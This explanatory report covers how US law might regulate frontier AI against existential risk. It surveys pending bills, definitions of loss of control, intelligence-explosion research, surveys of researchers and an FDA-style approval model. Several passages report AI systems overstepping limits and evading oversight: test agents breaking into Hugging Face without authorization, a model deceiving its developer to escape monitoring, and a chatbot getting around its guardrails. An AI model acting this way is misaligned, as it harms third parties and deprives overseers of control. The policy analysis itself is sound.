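# What would make AI regulation effective against existential risk, and why scientists find the question hard

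## The question and the terms it uses

Regulating AI against existential risk means using law to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing human extinction or permanently ending human control over the future. This is a small part of AI law. US state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects ranging from deepfakes to biased hiring software (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*). The best-known state laws on catastrophic risk, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, were both enacted in the last four months of that year.

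Some of the most prominent warnings about AI come from people who build it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, likens the companies' pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette. Both remarks appear in the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). But warning about the danger doesn't settle how to regulate it, and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who has warned as publicly as anyone, has admitted that he had no policy answer.

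### Existential risk and loss of control

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. Legislators use a much lower threshold. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Humanity would recover even from a disaster a thousand times worse. The low threshold is practical, because a court can count deaths and dollars but cannot wait to see whether a loss is permanent. The limit to a "single incident" is more troubling, because people could also lose their power gradually rather than in one event. California's and New York's laws have the same limit. An earlier federal draft, from June 2026, left it out, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's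 *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the FRONTIER Act, from July, includes it.

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer constrain, correct or stop an AI system in time to prevent serious harm. Official definitions differ on how severe the loss must be. Under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and does not specify whether they could regain it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) illustrates how broad the term has become by noting that, on the loosest reading, it covers a chatbot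 that gets around one of its own guardrails.

The most useful attempt at sorting this out is Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, reviewed 130 works, extracted 12 concrete scenarios and ranked them by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. The scenarios fell into three bands:

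- "deviation", which does some harm but less than US agencies require before they treat an event as national in scale;
- "bounded" loss of control, which does great damage and which people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost;
- "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and ends in extinction.

Existential risk is somewhat wider than Apollo's strict band. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that people might survive an irreversible loss of control but be locked into a marginal role indefinitely. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption by AI could make people lose control without the AI gaining any.

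### Frontier models and superintelligence

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since "most capable" is hard to enforce, drafters use measurable criteria. The FRONTIER Act would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). This is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, instead uses financial thresholds of more than $100 million in computing costs to train the system and at least $500 million in revenue from it in the previous year.

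Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system exists to measure, so the main bill on the subject, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, uses a list of abilities as its criteria. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill in September 2026. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, paraphrases the criteria, which include the ability to accelerate AI research, to get into secured systems without authorization, and to keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. Existing models arguably meet the first two. How much the bill would forbid therefore depends heavily on whether a system must meet every criterion or only some.

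### Misuse and loss of control

In misuse, a person wants the harm and uses AI to cause it. Anthropic reported a clear case in 2025, an espionage campaign in which human operators chose the organizations to break into and had the company's Claude model do much of the hacking. In a loss of control, the system does something that the people responsible for it do not want and cannot prevent in time. A mild example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the platform without the company's authorization. The test itself prompted the models to look for advanced ways of breaking into computers, so the attack was not purely a loss of control. It also falls well short of the Safety Report's definition, since people regained control.

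The difference matters to a legislator because it determines whom the law can deter. The threat of prison can deter a spy or a terrorist, but when control fails there may be no culprit, and the threat of punishment can work only by making the developer more careful beforehand.

### What makes the problem unusual for a regulator

Most safety law grew out of accidents. After an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause and the authority changes the rule. Curl and Rozenshtein describe a general trade-off between rules that respond to harm and rules that prevent it. Responding to harm lets society learn and adjust, while prevention is worth more when nobody can undo the harm, but it requires someone to predict the harm and may forbid too much. Loss of control over AI could be an extreme case of harm that nobody can undo. If it is, regulators would have no chance to apply what they learned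 from it.

Predictions are also poor, because the severe form has no full precedent. The Safety Report calls such scenarios "hypothesised" and says that experts disagree about their likelihood. It describes the risk as uncertain in likelihood but potentially extreme in severity. Regulators of aircraft or medicines can use failure rates, while AI regulators have laboratory tests, a few incidents like the one in July, and arguments.

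Another difficulty is that product law usually starts to apply when a company sells something, but the danger from an AI model may begin earlier, while the developer is training it or using it internally. For example, OpenAI had not released the model behind the Hugging Face breach.

Regulation should be easier when there are few developers to inspect. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, describes its targets as a "handful of companies" in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), few enough for an inspectorate to know each one. But some of the world's leading developers are Chinese, and Congress cannot send inspectors there. It can influence them only indirectly, for instance by restricting the supply of chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how lawmakers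 are trying to attach new limits on chip sales to China to the annual defense bill. Opponents of any restriction on American companies also argue that a foreign rival will continue regardless.

### The instruments

A law can use six main instruments against this risk, and most serious bills combine several.

An approval regime forbids an activity until an authority permits it, as Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would do for the release of advanced models. Disclosure rules require developers to publish their safety plans or report dangerous events to the government, as California has required of large developers since January 2026. In an independent audit, a body that the developer does not control checks its safety practices. Illinois will require one every year from 2028, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (2026). Liability makes a company pay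 for harm after it occurs, which may also make the company more careful beforehand. Prohibition forbids an activity outright, as would the bill described in Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Public investment pays for the government's own expertise. A House draft in June would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body for AI testing and standards, $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

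### Five tests of effectiveness

The following chapters compare proposals using five questions devised for the purpose. No statute or agency uses these questions as a set, but they overlap with the seven design factors that Curl and Rozenshtein propose for AI policy in general.

1. **Does the rule reach the dangerous activity?** Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Yet it would cover only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) makes plain. The breach began in a structured test of an unreleased model. The revenue condition may open another gap, since a new system could have no earnings from the year before.

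2. **Can the regulator detect danger in time?** Under the same bill, companies would have 15 days to report an incident. What counts as an incident matters as much as the deadline. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the June draft did not require actual harm, so that a near miss could count, whereas the state laws did require it. But the draft also omitted something the state laws contain, the case in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring.

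3. **Can it stop the activity?** This takes legal power and technical ability together. The Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown and fine a company $20 million for each day of defiance. No fine helps if the company itself cannot stop the system, which is why the bill would also oblige companies to maintain the means of doing so.

4. **Will those who matter comply?** They include the least careful developer at the frontier, developers in other countries, and the governments that would have to enforce the rule against companies they regard as national assets. If the cautious obey and the reckless do not, the law may simply hand the lead to the reckless.

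5. **Can the rule be corrected when it proves wrong?** "Three years is a lifetime in AI," the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia said of a plan to suspend state rules for that long, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Colorado shows that correction can come quickly and still leave people arguing over whether it was one. The state passed a law on algorithmic discrimination in May 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in May 2026 with a version that, in the view of the privacy group EPIC, drops important safety and testing requirements.

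A rule could pass all five and still be a bad one because of its side effects. A ban on all large-scale computing would address the danger, but it would also end much medical research and weather forecasting. Credible figures for the cost of regulation are scarce. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Some $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, which rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is of little use for estimating the cost of rules for a handful of frontier developers.

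Curl and Rozenshtein observe that developers initially bear the cost of preventive rules and usually pass it on to customers, while the harm from waiting falls first on victims, who must then seek compensation. After an existential catastrophe, no court would be left to award it. This is a strong reason to accept some cost for prevention, but how much is unclear because there is no agreement on how likely such a catastrophe is.

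### Federal law in early December 2026

The United States has no federal statute that sets binding safety duties for frontier developers. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord in September, and a White House task force wants frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Even the administration's attempts to preempt state laws, meaning to displace them with federal law, consist of an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

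Bullis (2026) counted dozens of AI bills by mid-September in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) single out three in *The strongest AI bills yet*: the MONITOR Act, a revised FRONTIER Act, and a draft SAFE AI Act, the only one with a Republican sponsor. All three would create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The Associated Press reported on December 4 that lawmakers had still not agreed on the core of AI legislation. They have not settled whether federal rules should override state ones, or whether AI needs its own Senate committee. Lieu wants his shutdown bill passed before the current Congress ends.

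In January the Democrats take control of both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Trump, who has objected to anything that might hinder the industry, can still veto bills. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, and ending a Senate filibuster takes 60, so no AI bill that splits Congress strictly along party lines can become law.

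## Why knowledge of the danger does not tell scientists which rules would work

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Elon Musk and the White House asked for his advice, but he had little to give. Royle (2023), in *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked*, quotes him telling the *Guardian*, "I'm not a policy guy." He wished he had a remedy like "Just stop burning carbon, and you'll be OK," but he couldn't see one. Lambert (2023), in *Is AI a danger to humanity or our salvation?*, reports that later that spring he told an audience in Cambridge he had decided to "shout fire" without knowing what to do about it "or which way to run".

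Hinton disagreed with the government's national security view of AI and, as a socialist, objected to private ownership of "the means of computation". These political opinions did not follow from his work on neural networks, and neither was a rule that a legislature could pass. He later favored a regulator like the one for medicines.

### The comparison with climate change

Hinton's contrast is sound in one important respect. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne of it does about the same damage whoever emits it, and an inspector can estimate a power station's emissions from the fuel it burns. The law can therefore use the tonne as its unit. A government can tax or cap tonnes emitted, and economists can argue about the right price without first agreeing on what to count. Methane and other gases make the counting harder, but climate scientists have a standard way of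 converting them into equivalent tonnes of carbon dioxide.

Governments signed the UN climate convention in 1992, and annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half. Governments knew what to cut, but they still disagreed about who should cut first, who should pay, and what to do about countries that refused. AI regulation faces the same disputes, and it also lacks a unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide for measuring what to limit.

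The closest equivalent in AI to a tonne of carbon is the computing operation, which is why the FRONTIER Act and other measures use compute thresholds. The two are only loosely alike, because developers keep finding more efficient methods, so the same amount of computation produces a more capable model each year. Climate scientists can also say roughly how much warming a given cut in emissions would avoid, but nobody can say how much a given cut in computation would reduce the chance of losing control of AI.

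### From a hazard to a rule

Between a warning and a working rule lie at least six questions, and they call for different kinds of competence.

| Question | What is needed to answer it |
|---|---|
| What could go wrong? | Machine learning research and forecasting |
| Which acts of developers would cause it? | Machine learning research and knowledge of how the companies work |
| Which of those acts can a law observe and compel? | Law, auditing and computer security |
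| How would companies and states respond? | Economics and the study of international relations |
| Could an agency administer the rule? | Public administration |
| What cost is justified? | A value judgment, with estimates from economists |

Regulating AI soon raises questions outside computer science, as a recent proposal shows. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) examines what might happen if AI systems took over the work of building AI. Its 22 authors include Hinton; Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him; Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI; and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as a feedback loop in which AI systems produce better AI systems, which then do research faster still, so that years of progress take months or less. One measure it suggests is a limit on how much AI capabilities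 may increase within a given period.

Machine learning research contributes a good deal to our understanding of what could go wrong. The paper's central quantity is *r*, the returns to research effort, which measures whether the AI workforce would grow fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. If *r* is below 1, progress fades after AI takes over the research. At exactly 1 it continues at a steady pace, and above 1 it accelerates. Ho and Whitfill estimate *r* at between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed at those levels and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half.

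But limited computing power may well get in the way. Researchers need it to test their ideas, and if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not cause an explosion. Nobody knows yet whether experiments have to grow that way. Researchers also lack direct evidence on how much the length of training runs, which can take three months or more, would slow progress. And some scientists of equal standing have rejected the idea of a takeover by AI. Yann LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 award, called it "very, very low-probability and preventable rather easily" in 2023, as Lambert reported.

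If the hazard is real, the dangerous act would be an AI company handing its own research over to AI systems, especially once staff stop checking the work, because a flawed system could pass its flaws on to its successors. Researchers can study how well people or other AI systems oversee automated research. They are less able to identify the management decision at which oversight lapses, and a rule would have to name that decision.

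A speed limit also requires a way to measure speed, and Anthropic's own figures, which Chan and colleagues cite, show how hard it would be to choose one. By May 2026, AI systems were writing over 80% of the company's approved code. Yet in August they were completing only 26% of its research and development work with no more than high-level human supervision. Automation looks nearly complete by the first measure but far from complete by the second. A company close to a legal limit would prefer whichever measure let it carry on. A lawyer drafting the rule would have to decide which figure the developer must report, who may check it, and whether the definition would survive a challenge in court.

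Scientists also can't use computer science to predict how companies and states would react to a rule. A company might relabel its research as product development or move it abroad. China might slow down too, or use the chance to catch up. According to the paper, a state that expects a rival to gain a decisive military lead might threaten or take preemptive action, and a badly designed rule could let a government hold back every company except its favorite.

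An agency would then have to run the scheme. The paper cites existing models such as the inspectors whom the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at power plants. Whether an AI agency could recruit similar inspectors, and whether they could act within weeks, depends on pay scales, hiring rules and legal powers.

Finally, a speed limit that worked would also delay any medicines that faster AI might have helped to find. Economists can estimate the harm from such a delay, but how much of it to accept for a given reduction in the chance of extinction is a value judgment, on which even leading computer scientists have no special authority. A mistake on any of the six questions could make the rule useless, and even perfect knowledge of the hazard would leave most of them unanswered.

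### Trans-science, the dilemma of control and the honest broker

Scholars of science policy described much of this difficulty long before anyone applied it to AI. Alvin Weinberg, the physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, coined the word "trans-science" in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972) for questions that people can put to science but science can't answer. His main example was low-level radiation. He calculated that a laboratory would need about eight billion mice to test directly whether 150 millirem raises their mutation rate by half a percent. Very rare accidents posed a similar problem. To measure the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure directly, someone would have to build perhaps 1,000 reactors and run them for 10,000 years.

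The probability of permanently losing control of AI is trans-scientific in this sense, arguably more so than the probability in Weinberg's reactor example. Nuclear engineers can at least combine the failure rates of pumps and valves into an estimate, but AI regulators have no such rates. Some other open questions about AI are ordinary scientific ones. For example, Chan and colleagues think more data could settle whether limited computing power would hold back automated research. Much of the relevant data is available only inside the companies, so a government may need a reporting rule before it can find out whether it needs any others.

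Weinberg thought scientists had a duty to tell the public clearly where the science stops, and "I'm not a policy guy" was a good answer by that standard.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that people can easily change a technology while it is young, but they can't yet foresee what harm it will do. By the time they can see the harm, the technology is so embedded in the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission of the early twentieth century, which considered dust from untarred roads the most serious problem with the motor car. The commissioners could still have shaped the car's future easily, but they had no way of foreseeing smog or suburbs.

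Collingridge thought forecasting was largely hopeless and recommended decisions that people could easily reverse if they turned out to be wrong. That is good advice for most AI policy, but it helps little against a harm that nobody can undo. An intelligence explosion would also shorten the time, perhaps to months, between when it is too early to know which rules are needed and when it is too late to impose them. The same dilemma underlies the dispute over whether legislators should wait for better evidence before they act.

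Roger Pielke Jr., an American political scientist, took up the position of the scientists themselves in *The Honest Broker* (2007). He distinguished four roles:

- the pure scientist, who publishes findings and leaves their use to others;
- the science arbiter, who answers factual questions that officials ask;
- the issue advocate, who argues for a particular policy;
- the honest broker, who sets out the available policies and explains how each fits the evidence, and leaves the choice to the people in office.

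A scientist's proper role depends on the problem. Bao (2022), in *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, explains Pielke's view that science can lead people to a decision only when they broadly agree on the outcome they want and uncertainty is low. Pielke gave the example of people in a building who learn that a tornado is heading toward them. That information practically settles what to do, because they all want to live and know where the basement is.

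Existential risk resembles Pielke's tornado example in that nearly everyone wants to survive. But scientists disagree about whether a catastrophe is coming, and nobody has found a reliable way to prevent one. The possible rules would also burden developers, patients and rival countries very differently. That leaves scientists with two of Pielke's roles, the advocate and the honest broker. Pielke accepted open advocacy but objected to advocates who present their preferred policy as though science required it. This risk is considerable with AI, because people can easily give a famous scientist's opinion about licensing the authority of that scientist's work on neural networks. An honest broker needs to know all six questions well, and Pielke thought a committee with varied expertise was more likely to manage that than an individual.

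### What surveys of researchers can show

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London, in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, tried to survey the profession beyond famous researchers such as Hinton, Bengio and LeCun. They compiled a list of people who had posted AI papers to a large online archive between January 2020 and February 2024, picked 99,516 of them at random and emailed them a questionnaire. The survey ran from June 20 to July 22, 2024, and the results came out in March 2026.

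The reported response rate of 7.6% matches the 7,595 people who started the survey. Of these, 5,318 finished it, and the analysis included 4,260, or about 4% of those invited. More than three quarters of respondents worked in universities or other research organizations, and the questionnaire was available only in English. The team accepts that some self-selection is likely. With so few replies, the results could differ somewhat from the views of the profession as a whole, and there is no way to tell in which direction.

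One survey question asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O'Donovan and colleagues sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three per answer. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, and a separate category, alignment and control, for 4.0%. The researchers present the low figure for existential risk as a corrective to the subject's prominence in media and policy, and they urge policymakers to work on present harms "rather than speculating on future potential risks".

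The question can't support such a strong conclusion. Respondents named only their single greatest worry, so the results don't show how many take existential risk seriously but worry more about something else. A lesser worry may still justify precautions. The categories also overlap. An answer about terrorists using AI to make a weapon would probably count as malicious use, even if the respondent had human extinction in mind. And the answers date from mid-2024, before AI systems did much of the coding at the companies that build them.

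A survey that asked for probabilities gave a very different impression. In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of those who answered gave at least a one in ten chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues object that the survey came from an organization focused on existential risk, and that it treated researchers' expertise as an ability to see the future. The second objection is strong, because skill in training models is no proof of skill in forecasting. But it applies just as much to anyone who uses the 3% as evidence that the risk is small. Both surveys measure opinions, which partly reflect broader expectations. In the London survey, about 5% of those who thought artificial general intelligence inevitable named existential risk or alignment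 as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not.

Surveys are more useful for finding out whom researchers would trust to make the rules. Bao gave AI scientists in the United States a list of 13 groups and asked which should have a say in developing new regulations. University scientists came first, with 91%. Regulatory agencies got 79%, citizens 76%, Congress 61%, large technology companies 47% and the White House 43%. About 30% of respondents belonged to a cluster that would include nearly every group. Another 17% were reluctant to include almost any group, though most of them still included university scientists. The answers were yes or no, so they don't show how much weight respondents would give each group.

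An older survey supports the same conclusion. In 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues questioned 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and reported the results in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). On a trust scale from 0 to 3, respondents rated scientific associations and intergovernmental research organizations highest, with scores above 2. The European Union scored 1.98. Respondents who did research in the United States gave the American military 0.73, about half the score the American public gave it. Some 68% of respondents wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, but that is not agreement on a policy.

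The bodies that researchers trust most have almost no power to compel anyone. Scientific associations can't fine a developer or inspect a data center. Congress can authorize both, but nearly four in ten of Bao's respondents did not choose Congress. If scientists drafted the rules alone, they would probably be weakest on the legal and administrative questions that officials know most about.

### A gap that runs both ways

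Officials also have gaps in their knowledge, which are harder to fill than in most industries. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief from the Canadian AI institute Mila, von Knebel observes that almost all the expertise needed to govern frontier AI is in the companies a regulator would oversee. These companies pay more than governments do, and they can keep technical details secret as intellectual property. One danger is "information capture", in which a company overwhelms the regulator with complicated material or passes on only the evidence that suits it. This can happen even to an honest regulator if it lacks the means to check what the company provides.

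Boeing lobbied for several decades for the right to certify parts of its own work. Von Knebel argues that this contributed to the 737 MAX disasters, in which critical safety problems went unnoticed. This is a warning for AI regulators, who would have to inspect systems that are far less well understood than aircraft.

Governments can borrow expertise in several ways, each with some risk of capture. They can take staff on loan from industry, but there is evidence that commissioners who later take industry jobs become friendlier to industry in their last year in office. Other studies, which von Knebel also cites, find that companies often prefer to hire the tougher regulators, presumably because those regulators know more. An advisory panel is cheap and quick to set up, but its conclusions can depend on who is chosen to sit on it. The European Union's expert group on AI had only four ethicists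 among its 52 members, and it dropped its proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens. Broad public consultations favor whoever can afford to write the most detailed submission.

Regulators who hired away the companies' best people would still not fully understand AI systems, because the developers don't fully understand them either. Michael Luck, who directed an AI institute at King's College London, told Lambert that the engineering had "moved way ahead of the science".

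Policymakers have sometimes written rules that depend on reliable technical methods scientists did not yet have. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared official documents from the European Union, the United States and China with the technical methods then available. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them using standardized, state-of-the-art protocols, but for many risks no evaluation existed, and for others nobody knew how reliable the results were. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report large training runs to the government, but the government had no way to verify whether a company was training a large model. Chinese regulations require providers of recommendation algorithms to spread "positive energy" and prevent negative information, but the available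 techniques for giving a model particular values sometimes fail, and users can get around them.

Laws can force companies to invent the tools they need to comply. Car makers fitted catalytic converters because American law set emission limits that existing engines could not meet. This worked because inspectors could measure exhaust gases and see whether a car passed. If a law requires a company to keep its model safe but there is no agreed test of safety, the company has no clear target and inspectors cannot check whether it has complied. Reuel and colleagues add that badly designed requirements can favor large established companies, which can more easily afford to comply.

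Employees of the leading companies have come to a similar conclusion about slowing AI down. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement of July 2026, 1,386 of them wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of progress across the industry. Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop such tools. One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, warned that a bad implementation "can make things worse". The signatories thought the danger serious enough to sign a public statement about it, but they asked for help in making a rule possible and did not propose one.

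### Advisory bodies and their limits

Governments have responded to the gap mainly by setting up bodies to inform them. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, brings together more than 100 experts to review the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers might manage them. It deliberately recommends no specific policies, which makes it easier for governments with opposing views to support and keeps its writers close to the role of Pielke's science arbiter. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a broader body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members must produce a yearly summary that is relevant to policy but doesn't prescribe it. Neither group is assigned to work out how a company would evade a rule or how many inspectors an agency would need.

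The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation employ technical staff who test models themselves, so their governments depend less on what developers choose to report. But the institutes rely largely on companies' cooperation for access to the models, and neither can forbid a release.

In their paper, Chan and colleagues go further than any of these bodies in recommending what governments should do. Its authors include the economist Anton Korinek, the philosopher Hilary Greaves and the legal scholar Christoph Winter, which reflects an effort to cover more of the six questions. They ask governments to find out how far companies have automated AI research, develop ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and prepare society for the consequences.

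The reporting requests are the most specific. Companies would report the share of research contributions that AI systems produce, how fast algorithms become more efficient, and how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI labor. They would also report incidents involving internal systems and how they decide whether to use such systems more widely. An official could turn much of this into a reporting form. The paper also says that governments could require independent evaluation of systems before internal use, or place outside auditors inside certain companies.

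They are much less definite about constraint. They say policymakers "should consider" setting conditions for continued development, preparing ways to pause particular research workloads at data centers, and requiring companies to run certain systems on networks with no outside connection. They mention the speed limit only as an example of a condition, and they give neither a number nor a unit of capability for it. They leave policymakers to work out which companies should face the strictest reporting and auditing, and they even leave open whether public policy should govern these decisions. Their shorter version for policymakers, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which the research organization GovAI published on September 28, is more direct. It lists "setting a speed limit on capabilities growth" among the ways to meet an urgent priority, but it gives no number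 either.

The authors have good reasons to be vague. They describe the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed, so a precise threshold would suggest knowledge that they don't have. A group that includes employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft may also find it easier to agree on a list of options than on a limit that would bind those companies. But a statute needs a number or some other definite test. The drafters of the FRONTIER Act chose an amount of computation, and if scientists don't supply a better figure, legislators and the companies' lobbyists will have to settle on one.

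## Government approval before release, and liability after harm

Congress could let someone else choose a number. Under an approval regime, the agency that permits a release decides what evidence it wants. Liability leaves legislators even less to decide, since the developer chooses its own precautions and pays if they fail. Someone still has to judge how dangerous the model is, either an official under approval or the developer under liability.

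### Hinton's case for approval

By the autumn of 2026 Hinton had a policy to propose, an authority like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He called for it in a *Guardian* interview relayed by Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*. Companies would have to give the authority "very good statistical evidence" that a model does more good than harm before releasing it. He didn't want to leave the matter to the courts because of thalidomide, a 1950s sedative that caused severe birth defects. It showed, he said, that "releasing and then suing them isn't the right way to do it". According to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*, he said on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* that convincing the FDA costs about a billion dollars, and called that process "the very least we should have for AI". Mint reported from another interview that he wants regulation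 to steer AI developers toward products that help people. He doesn't want to stop them from developing AI or getting rich from it.

The thalidomide case supports his proposal well. The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling the drug in 1957, and other companies sold it in dozens of countries. More than 10,000 babies were born with malformed limbs or other damage. In the United States, the drug company Richardson-Merrell applied to the FDA for approval in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer who handled the application, thought the evidence of safety was thin and kept asking for more until the company gave up. When she first refused, nobody had collected figures showing a danger to unborn children. She didn't need them, because the law required the company to show that the drug was safe, and it had not done so.

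The courts were much slower. West German prosecutors did not bring the company's managers to trial until 1968, and the case ended in 1970 without a verdict, after the company agreed to pay 100 million marks in compensation. By then many of the children were about ten years old.

Even the United States did not avoid the harm entirely. While Kelsey waited for evidence, Richardson-Merrell gave the pills to more than 1,000 doctors for what it called clinical investigation, and nearly 20,000 patients took them. The FDA counted 17 American children with defects linked to the drug. In 1962 Congress tightened the rules for trials and began to require proof that a drug works. Requiring approval before release would leave a similar gap for AI if a developer used a powerful model internally for months before applying to release it.

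### From drug trials to model trials

Most steps in the approval of a medicine have a plausible counterpart for a frontier model.

| Step | Medicine | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work | The maker tests the drug on cells and animals, then notifies the FDA, which has 30 days to object to trials on people | The developer tests the model on isolated computers before its staff use it |
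| Phase 1 | A few dozen people, usually healthy, take the drug to establish a safe dose | A small team uses the model with few tools and no internet connection |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients take it, and doctors watch for benefits and side effects | Outside testers give it real tasks and try to make it misbehave |
| Phase 3 | Several hundred to several thousand patients take part, usually in comparison with a placebo or an existing treatment | A limited group of customers uses it, in comparison with the previous model |
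| Application | The maker must show that the drug is safe and effective for a stated use | The developer must show that the model does more good than harm |
| Decision | The FDA approves the drug or explains why it will not | The regulator approves the model, refuses it or permits only some uses |
| After approval | The maker reports side effects, and the FDA can withdraw approval | The developer reports incidents, and the regulator can order it to withdraw the model |

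The early phases of drug testing are a poor model for AI, because a drug trial endangers mainly the volunteers, who have agreed to take part. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test that the company had not agreed to take part in. An AI regulator would therefore need to take more care than the FDA does in approving trials, and might also need to approve the training that comes before them.

Applying this kind of approval to AI is harder still. The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its harms for a particular illness, so it can approve a drug for cancer that it would never approve for headaches. A general-purpose model has no single use, so a regulator would have to weigh benefits as different as tutoring and drug discovery against what might be a small chance of catastrophe. It would also have to decide when a changed model counts as a new one, since a developer may revise its model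 every few weeks, while a pill keeps the same chemical formula for decades. Withdrawal works only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. Once the developer has published the weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's behavior, nobody can recall every copy.

Hinton's estimate of a billion dollars is about right for a medicine. *Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine to Market* (2020), by Olivier Wouters and colleagues, found a median cost of $985 million. But that figure includes the cost of failed drugs and the return investors could have earned elsewhere, so it is not what it costs to satisfy the FDA about one successful product.

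Kelsey's two legal advantages are much easier to apply to AI than the trials are. Congress can put the burden of proof on the developer and give an official the power to refuse approval, whatever the state of the science.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill and its predecessors

The best-known bipartisan bill on testing before release includes neither. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate on September 29, 2025. It would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing program within 90 days of the bill becoming law. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and weights. A developer that refused could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million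 a day. That minimum is a twentieth of the daily fine in the AI Kill Switch Act, although a court could impose a larger one.

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes this as pre-market approval, but the bill doesn't require a model to pass any test. A developer that had taken part and provided the materials could release its model the next day, even if the model had failed every test. A hostile department might try to delay a release by claiming that the developer had not fully participated, but the developer would probably challenge that claim in court.

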